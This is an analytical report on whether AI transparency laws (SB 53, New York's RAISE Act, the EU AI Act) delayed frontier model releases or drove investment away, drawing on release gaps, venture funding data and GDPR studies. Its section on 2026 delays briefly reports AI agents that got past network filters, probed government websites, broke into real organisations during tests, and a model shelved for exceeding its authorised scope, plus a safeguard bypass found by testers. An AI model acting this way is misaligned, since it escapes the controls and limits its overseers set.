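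If development would otherwise have accelerated, an unchanged or even faster pace could conceal a slowdown. Suppose AI assistance alone would have cut the average time between records from 51 days to 41. An actual average of 46 days would look like progress, even though something had added five days to the average gap. The cause might be SB 53, a chip shortage, harder technical problems or the security work that several companies took on that summer.

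There is some reason to doubt that the hidden slowdown is large. Epoch AI dates the last sharp acceleration of its index to April 2024, when the rate of improvement nearly doubled, and links it roughly to the rise of reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering). Since September 2024 the best score has risen in a nearly straight line. So the index didn't visibly speed up in 2025 either, when companies were already using AI to write code and California had no disclosure law in force. Writing more code may not raise benchmark scores proportionally.

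Competition also pushed companies to release sooner. The Decoder reports that the top place on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model has kept it for about seven weeks. In December 2025 OpenAI hurried out GPT-5.2 after Google's Gemini 3 did well on major benchmarks, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*. Google sped up in turn, and when it released Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026, the model-testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence". If a law added a week to each launch while competition took off two, the release dates would show only that launches came a week sooner.

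Companies might also have brought releases forward to get them out before the law took effect. Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025, and developers set three records between then and New Year. If they had rushed those releases, we would expect a lull afterwards. There is no obvious sign of one, since the next record came 56 days after GPT-5.2 Pro, close to the 2025 average of 51. Storyboard18's account of GPT-5.2 mentions Google but not California.

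### How long a delay would have to be to show

If SB 53 delays every launch by ten days, then without the law GPT-5.3 Codex would have come out on 26 January instead of 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro on 23 February instead of 5 March. The two launches are 28 days apart either way. A fixed delay therefore lengthens only the gap that spans 1 January, when the law took effect, and leaves the pace of later releases unchanged.

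Nobody could detect a ten-day delay from that single 56-day gap, because the gaps that ended in 2025 ranged from 16 to 104 days. The number of records in a given period is hardly more useful. If records come about 51 days apart, a ten-day delay has roughly a one-in-five chance of pushing one record past the end of the period. Every model would have to be about seven weeks late for the count to drop by one on average.

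A delay could instead build up from one model to the next, if reports pile up on the same few evaluators and lawyers. Each gap would then grow, which is easier to detect, but still hard with so few releases. The table has seven gaps ending in 2025 and six ending in 2026, and in both years a typical gap differs from the average by about 28 days (the standard deviation). The uncertainty in the difference between the two averages is therefore roughly:

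$$28 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{7}+\frac{1}{6}} \approx 16 \text{ days}$$

A difference generally has to be about twice this size before it is unlikely to be chance, so the law would have had to add about a month to the average gap for the effect to stand out. The average fell from 51 days to 44. Without Fable 5.1, which held the record for only two days, it rose slightly, to 53. Both changes are too small to distinguish from chance. The calculation is also generous, because it treats the gaps as independent random draws even though rival companies watch each other's launches.

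The scores are too imprecise to reveal a ten-day delay. At 14 points a year, such a delay would lower them by about 0.4 points, but Epoch's two editions differ by 1.5 points on Fable 5, equal to 39 days of progress.

Even the release dates can be uncertain by more than the delay we are looking for. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 before outsiders could use it, and Mowshowitz complains in *AI #192* that Google tends to give people access only weeks after an announcement. Denar reports that selected partners, by contrast, had been using Fable 5.2 in preview for some time before its launch on 9 November. Such a preview can count as deployment under SB 53, so the report on Fable 5.2 may have been due well before the date a release table would record.

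### New York's effect before 2027

In 2026, New York's RAISE Act could have affected releases only through developers' preparations for it, which could have either delayed releases or sped them up. A company that reassigned evaluators to prepare for the act might have finished a model later, while one that wanted to avoid the act's rules might have launched in December 2026 instead of January 2027, making the pace of releases in 2026 look faster.

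Neither effect is likely to have been large. California already required nearly the same framework and report, so a company would have gained almost nothing by hurrying a launch into December. Release dates can't separate any effect of New York's law from that of California's, because the same companies were adjusting to both at once. Better evidence for 2026 would be records of preparation, such as the date a developer hired compliance staff or revised its framework and gave New York's law as the reason.

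### What held models back in 2026

In 2026, companies released several models behind schedule and paused some of their training. Most of these delays were far longer than any a transparency report is likely to cause, and the people responsible usually explained them.

| What stopped or waited | How long | Who decided | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access to Claude Mythos (April) | About two months, until a restricted version came out | Anthropic | The model was too useful for hacking |
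| Claude Fable 5 (June) | 19 days, after its launch | US government | Cyber risk |
| GPT-5.6 (June to July) | About two weeks | US government | Cyber risk |
| Some training at OpenAI (August) | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | OpenAI | Security after the Hugging Face attack |
| Some training at Anthropic (August) | Several weeks | Anthropic | Security after its own models' break-ins |
| A Muse model (by September) | Unclear | Meta | Safety and security |
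| Most work with OpenAI's strongest models (September) | Until OpenAI trusted its new safeguards | OpenAI | Agents had got past network controls |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October) | Never released; a successor came in November | OpenAI | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 as about as good as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, or slightly worse. OpenAI relied on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests, but Britain's AI Security Institute had found a way round them after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. SB 53 applied to both companies, so it can't explain why only Anthropic restricted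 its model.

Withholding Mythos may also have distorted the count of records. Epoch's table doesn't include the Mythos preview. Fable 5, which set the record in June, was a restricted version of the same system. If Anthropic had released a version to the public in April, the record might have come two months earlier.

The suspension of Fable 5 was a federal action, and accounts differ on how much it covered. De Mooy wrote that an export control order shut down Anthropic's "frontier models" for 19 days, while Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, mentions only that concerns about cyber risk had blocked the deployment of Fable. These accounts could both be accurate if the order covered Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 but not Anthropic's older models. This is an inference, but Anthropic's release of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, on 30 June, during or just after the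 shutdown, is consistent with it. Epoch dates Fable 5's release to 9 June, before the order, so the suspension interrupted sales of an already released model and isn't reflected in the release dates.

The same concerns delayed GPT-5.6. According to Hashim, the White House told OpenAI in late June not to release the model publicly yet, and Sam Altman wrote to staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview. Axios reported that the government wanted time to finish its own testing framework. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, about two weeks later. Hashim calls this a licensing regime, whereas SB 53 does not require government approval to release a model.

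OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face attack. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release while it improved security, isolation and monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Standart also reports that GPT-6 Astra was temporarily delayed for the same kind of work, but doesn't give the length of the delay. A two-week pause in training doesn't necessarily make the next model two weeks late, because staff can use the time for tests and product work they would otherwise do later.

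Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In November it announced a delay to training its next model. That model doesn't exist yet, so release dates can't show the delay's effect. Meta's delay is the least documented. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg mentioned it in September while arguing that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

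OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. The company said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, and resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. OpenAI attributed the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Both the filter incident and the probing could have contributed, since OpenAI disclosed the probing only hours before the pause became public.

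Within days, news came that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *AI #188*, attributes this to alignment failures and notes that the company still released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol. By mid-November, OpenAI had replaced the shelved model with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the new model beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out on October 1, customers would have had a better Astra at most about seven weeks sooner.

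None of these accounts gives a disclosure law as a reason. This is some evidence that such laws didn't cause the delays, because companies explained the longer ones in some detail and SB 53 still had critics who would have welcomed an example. But a disclosure law could still have caused short delays, which companies have little reason to announce, or contributed to a decision that a company explained in other terms.

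Critics cited SB 53 over at least two releases in 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex in February and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 in July, and both times they complained that the company had gone ahead. The Grok release may have violated the law, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*. In the same week, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 with an evaluation report that Transformer considered almost as good as those of Anthropic and OpenAI. If Transformer's suspicion about Grok is right, SB 53 may have delayed Meta, which complied, but not SpaceXAI.

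### How large the effect could have been

The date SB 53 took effect, 1 January 2026, puts a firmer limit on any delay from the law than the pace of records does. A developer with a finished model in December 2025 could have released it that month without a transparency report, and had a strong reason to do so if it expected the report to take long. Any delay the law caused therefore probably began no earlier than 1 January.

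On 5 February, 35 days after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, both major models. The law probably delayed neither by more than 35 days. In Epoch's table, xAI's first model of the year came out after 47 days and Google's main one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, after 49. Meta's came out after 97 days, so this method puts a much looser limit on any delay there.

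These are upper limits, and the real delays were almost certainly shorter. The law could have delayed GPT-5.3 Codex by the full 35 days only if OpenAI had finished everything except the report by New Year's Day, three weeks after it rushed out GPT-5.2. The main advantage of this limit over a comparison between years is that it doesn't depend on how fast AI would have advanced without SB 53. However, it applies only to the first release. Later delays could in principle have been longer, although a company's second report should be easier to write than its first, and OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro 28 days after GPT-5.3 Codex.

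So the law did not delay the leading developers' first releases by several months, which some of the 2024 warnings about SB 1047 might have led people to expect. The release dates are equally consistent with no delay and with a five-day delay to every model since January 2026, which would be shorter than the two weeks for which the federal government held back GPT-5.6. The dates don't show whether research slowed inside companies or whether a developer abandoned a model before anyone outside had heard of it.

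## Has investment moved?

Opponents of SB 53 and of the EU's model rules predicted that capital would leave. Since the laws took effect, frontier developers have raised more money than ever, and most of it has gone to companies in California. Europe receives far less, as it did long before the AI Act.

These totals make a mass withdrawal of investors from California unlikely. But they don't rule out an effect, because funding might have grown even faster without the laws. Economists have used a control group to look for such an effect in one earlier case, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

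### Funding before and after the laws

Companies in California raised $191.2 billion of venture capital in 2025, according to the yearbook of the American investors' association NVCA (2026). PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) covers the first half of 2026, SB 53's first six months in force. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a figure for AI investment in New York, and Tech.eu's *Europe’s biggest seed rounds of Q3 2026* (2026) gives third-quarter totals for European technology companies.

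| What the figure covers | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital for AI companies, United States | $209.0 billion in all of 2025 | $355.9 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| California's share of all US venture capital | About 60% in 2025 | At least 73% in the first half of 2026 |
| New York | $13 billion in 2025 (AI only, whole state) | $11.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (all industries, New York City) |
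| Europe, including Britain (all technology) | €11 billion in the third quarter of 2024; €21 billion in the third quarter of 2025 | €27.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |

The 73% is calculated from reported totals. According to PitchBook-NVCA, companies in the San Francisco Bay Area have raised $492 billion since the start of 2025. All of California raised $191.2 billion in 2025, so the Bay Area must have raised at least $300 billion in the first half of 2026, when the national total was $412.7 billion.

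Two companies account for most of that. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), using figures from the research firm CB Insights, reports that OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. Only $10 billion of OpenAI's total came in the third quarter. Excluding the two companies' first-half deals, the Bay Area received at least about 43% of the remaining money. We therefore can't tell from the dollar totals whether California's other AI companies gained or lost ground.

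OpenAI and Anthropic are outliers, but their funding is the most relevant in the country because they are among the few companies that carry SB 53's full duties. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in early September 2025, four weeks before Newsom signed the law, and at $965 billion after a $65 billion round in the second quarter of 2026. If they had expected SB 53 to slow Anthropic seriously, they should have been reluctant to pay five times as much for it. The law could still have lowered the price slightly, because the company's revenue was growing so fast that a small discount would be hard to detect.

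The number of deals better reflects investment in smaller companies, since it counts a $1 million deal the same as a $65 billion one. PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) put the Bay Area's share of American deals at 22% in the first three quarters of 2025, the second-highest share in a decade. In the second quarter of 2026, the Bay Area had 761 of about 3,650 deals, or 21%. That is a small drop, and most of the companies behind those deals have no duties under SB 53.

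We can't yet reliably compare investment in New York before and after its law, because the law's duties begin in January 2027 and the available figures cover different areas and periods. New York and Massachusetts together received nearly 15% of American venture capital in 2025. New York City and Boston received about 12% in the second quarter of 2026, or about 21% excluding Anthropic's $65 billion round, so whether the share appears to have fallen or risen depends on that one deal.

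Venture totals also overstate how much new money arrived. NVCA estimates that around 30% of AI capital in 2025 was circular, with large cloud companies investing in model developers that spend the money on cloud computing. PitchBook-NVCA note that $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round came from investors' earlier commitments.

Venture capital totals may fall in 2027 regardless of the laws' effects. xAI has become part of SpaceX, which has listed its shares, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed to go public. Companies that sell shares on the stock market mostly stop appearing in venture data. If California's total drops just as New York's law takes effect, the drop could be mistaken for capital flight, even though the largest companies would only have changed how they raise money.

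### Why moving an office or a data centre gains little

Capital spending by the large technology companies, most of it on data centres and chips, has also grown. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. These totals are worldwide, so they show that the companies haven't cut back, but not where they are building.

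Venture capital figures have a similar gap because they record where a company has its headquarters, not where it spends the money. An AI developer based in California could put every new building outside the state without changing California's share of venture capital.

Two Google announcements in Stanford HAI's timeline for 2025 show how easily investment plans could be misread. On 11 November, Google announced $6.4 billion for cloud infrastructure in Germany, where the AI Act's model duties had applied since August. Three days later, about six weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, it said it would invest $40 billion in Texas data centres and AI infrastructure through 2027. Without the German investment for comparison, the Texas plan could look like an escape from California.

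Neither investment changes what Google must disclose. If Google trains a Gemini model in Texas, California still requires a transparency report when the model is released there, and Google must still give the AI Office a Model Report when the model reaches the EU market. The Texas site would help Google avoid a law only if that law applied based on where a model is trained.

Access to electricity explains where companies build better than disclosure law does. PitchBook-NVCA's policy review describes permit delays, queues for grid connections and a shortage of transmission lines as threats to energy projects, and says that investors increasingly look at how soon a project can get power. In December 2025 Alphabet agreed to buy Intersect for $4.75 billion in cash plus assumed debt, to speed up its energy and data-centre construction. A company willing to buy another firm to get power sooner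 is unlikely to choose a site based on whether it must publish a system card there.

Researchers are harder to move than servers. PitchBook-NVCA write that few people can build frontier models and that they cluster on the West Coast, particularly in the Bay Area. Relocating a few dozen of them would probably cost more than complying with New York's original bill, even at the highest first-year estimate of about $843,000. That estimate is roughly 0.001% of Anthropic's latest funding round.

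A foreign developer that places a model on the European market must appoint a representative there, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI that Europe isn’t* (2026) from CEPS, a Brussels think tank.

The AI Act's reach is also limited, according to CEPS, because a developer that gives away its model weights and has no offices or assets in Europe can largely ignore European regulators. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Italy banned the company's app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic can't do the same without giving up their business of selling access to models on servers they control.

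The most direct evidence that these laws drive investment away would be a covered developer's statement that it had moved staff, a data centre or its headquarters because of one of them. At the end of June 2026, PitchBook-NVCA still listed OpenAI and Anthropic as San Francisco companies. NVCA's summary of 2025 mentions California's law (which it misnumbers as SB 54) but doesn't link it to any movement of money.

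Even if a company said it moved because of a disclosure law, the claim would need checking. A company that moves for lower taxes or cheaper power may prefer to blame a regulation it is lobbying against. If the move didn't change the company's legal duties, the law probably wasn't the main reason, unless the company feared a stricter one later. That fear is the most plausible way these laws could affect where companies locate, because a future law could regulate research inside a company as well as the models it sells. A state might be able to regulate that research only in laboratories on its own territory, so companies would have more reason to move them.

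### Europe's older gap

Europe's shortage of venture capital is much older than the AI Act. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that annual venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU over the past decade, against 0.7% in the United States. Since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, while the EU has had 11. Funds of that size can make the very large investments that frontier developers need.

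The gap between American and European private investment in AI grew sharply in 2025. According to Stanford HAI, investment rose 160.2% in the United States that year, to $285.9 billion, and 7.2% in Europe, to $20.9 billion. The American total therefore went from about 5.6 times the European total in 2024 to nearly 14 times in 2025.

European investment grew slightly, so the ratio changed because American investment grew faster. OpenAI's $40 billion round alone was almost twice Europe's total. OpenAI announced it in March, before the AI Act's model duties applied. Those duties covered only the last five months of the year, so it would be wrong to attribute the change to the Act.

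The same few companies affect the worldwide figures. Rzeczpospolita's *Spadek o jedną trzecią rok do roku. Polski rynek VC schłodzony* (2026) reports a World Intellectual Property Organization estimate that North America attracted about $213 billion of the $270 billion in AI venture capital in 2025, or 79%, and that its share rose to 86% by the middle of 2026. The newspaper attributes the increase to large funding rounds by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

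A comparison of third quarters looks worse for the AI Act. European technology funding went from growing faster than worldwide funding to growing more slowly, roughly when the Act's duties began. In Tech.eu's figures, European funding grew by 91% in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and by 32% in the following year. Worldwide funding grew by 38% in the first of those years, according to BusinessLIVE's *AI boom drives global venture funding to new heights* (2025), and by 53% in the second, according to National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026).

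The number of deals also fell more in Europe than worldwide. Kommersant reports that in the third quarter of 2026, when the Commission gained its power to fine, European deals fell by 21%, apparently from the previous quarter. Worldwide, deals fell by 14.1%.

These numbers are weak evidence against the Act, though an opponent could fairly cite them. Only about 24% of Europe's investment in the third quarter of 2026 went to AI companies, so most of the total went to companies that the model rules barely touch. CB Insights' list of Europe's biggest deals that quarter, for example, includes $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club. Britain, where the Act doesn't apply, received about 43% of the total. The European and worldwide growth rates also come from different databases.

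Figures for recent quarters also change as more deals are reported. Crunchbase, a funding database, first put worldwide funding in the third quarter of 2025 at $97 billion, then a year later at $104 billion. A correction of that size could remove much of the difference in deal counts.

Mistral, the French developer of large models, has had no obvious trouble raising money under the Act. It raised $2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, as the duties began, and $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as enforcement began. If the Act deterred investors from frontier development in Europe, Mistral should be among the first to have trouble raising money, because it presumably earns a larger share of its revenue there than OpenAI, which sells under the same rules.

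A better test would compare AI investment in the EU and Britain separately, before and after August 2025, leaving out the few largest deals.

### What happened after the EU's data protection law

The GDPR became enforceable on 25 May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) estimates the law's effect on investors using 21,726 venture deals in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. It counts the deals and dollars invested each week in each EU country and American state, then compares the change in the EU after the law took effect with the change in the United States, a method called difference-in-differences.

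Suppose that the EU and the United States each had 100 deals a week before the law. Afterwards the EU has 90 and the United States has 109. The EU's decline relative to the American trend is:

$$\frac{90/100}{109/100}-1 \approx -17\%$$

Jia, Jin and Wagman found that the number of weekly EU deals fell by 17.6% and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. The declines were largest for companies up to three years old. They estimated that these companies could lose between 3,604 and 29,819 jobs as a result.

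The method assumes that European and American investment would have followed the same trend without the GDPR. It can also exaggerate the effect when investment shifts from one place to the other. If the EU and America each have 100 deals a week and five of the EU's go to America instead, the EU has 95 and America has 105. The comparison then shows a decline of almost 10%, although the EU lost only 5% of its deals.

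The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, reduces this problem by also comparing the EU with the rest of the world, and it still finds a decline. It reports much smaller effects between the GDPR's adoption in 2016 and its enforcement in 2018 than afterwards. If investors respond to the AI Act in the same way, most of any effect would come after August 2026 and would not appear in the data so far.

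The first study covered only about four months after the law took effect. A press release from DCI, which promoted the research and appears to be connected with one of its funders, gives later estimates of 26.1% fewer monthly deals and 33.8% less money per deal. DCI also concedes that the long-run effect is unclear.

Some of the same economists returned to the question in 2025 with data from 2014 to 2019, this time separating deals by whether American or EU investors led them. EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63% relative to deals in American companies. EU deals led by EU investors fell by 12.98%, but that result was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. American and European investors also became about 37% more likely to fund a company together, usually with the Americans in a supporting role. So some American investors stayed in Europe but let a local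 partner lead. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it isn't an independent replication because it shares authors with the earlier study.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied products instead of investment. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, they examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of supply and demand, they estimated that the law reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

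Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control condition and omitted a key variable, so it probably overestimated how many apps the law had removed. They thought other changes might explain the departures better. For example, if Google had cleared out abandoned apps in the same months, a before-and-after comparison would count those removals as effects of the GDPR. The investment studies are stronger evidence because they have an American control group.

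### How far the comparison carries

The GDPR research is a good reason not to dismiss the claim that regulation can drive investment away. It also weakens part of the argument about location, because the GDPR applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans, much as the AI Act does, yet investment in EU companies still fell relative to American ones. A likely explanation is that a young European company finds most of its first customers at home, while an American one can wait years before entering Europe. Frontier developers sell almost everywhere from the start, so they have less to gain from being based elsewhere.

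The two kinds of law also have very different requirements. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* explains that the GDPR required app developers to ask permission before using customers' data for targeted advertising and similar purposes, and to let customers correct or erase it. Many apps made their money from that advertising. SB 53 requires a developer to describe a model's risks but doesn't stop it from selling the model to anyone.

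Company size also matters, because the GDPR covers companies with a handful of employees, while SB 53's full duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. The studies found the GDPR's worst effects among the youngest companies. A new company can't reach that revenue quickly, so an investor deciding whether to fund a two-year-old business has little reason to think about SB 53.

The AI Act falls between the two. It has no revenue test, it requires companies to reduce risks as well as report them, and its maximum fine for model providers, 3% of worldwide turnover, is close to the GDPR's 4%. Its rules for models could also create uncertainty like that which Jia and her co-authors blame for part of the GDPR's effect. In 2018, start-ups and investors didn't know which products would comply, and the large platforms they depended on announced their plans only around the day the law took effect.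 An investor in a European model developer today may not know what the AI Office will accept as an adequate evaluation. If the Act deters investment, it is more likely to deter it in developers just above its computing threshold than in OpenAI or Google.

### A survey of small technology firms

Critics could cite a survey published in October 2025 by The App Association, a trade group, as evidence that Europe's AI rules slow development. Nearly 60% of small European technology companies said regulations had delayed their product development, compared with 44% of small American ones (Jones, 2025, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). A third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply, while 60% had not.

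In the United States, 44% of firms reported delays even though the country had no broad federal AI law. The extra share of firms reporting delays in Europe is at most about 16 percentage points, and that difference covers every regulation the firms had in mind. Jones writes that the removed features largely concerned data handling and safety checks. Data handling suggests the GDPR at least as much as the AI Act, whose model duties had applied for only two months.

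The survey provides little evidence about frontier developers. Few small firms could afford to train a model above even the EU's threshold, and most presumably build products on models that other companies trained. The firms also reported whether they had experienced a delay but not how long it lasted, so a delay of an afternoon could count the same as a delay of a year. The App Association campaigns for lighter rules on its members' behalf, and members who think regulation has hurt them may have been more willing to answer.

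Its president, Morgan Reed, did tell Jones that Europe should avoid making it impossible to provide the "foundational models" that small businesses need, which is one way rules for large models could hurt small firms. If that were happening, those models would be reaching Europe late or not at all. GovAI found no such case among the public releases it tracked in early 2026.
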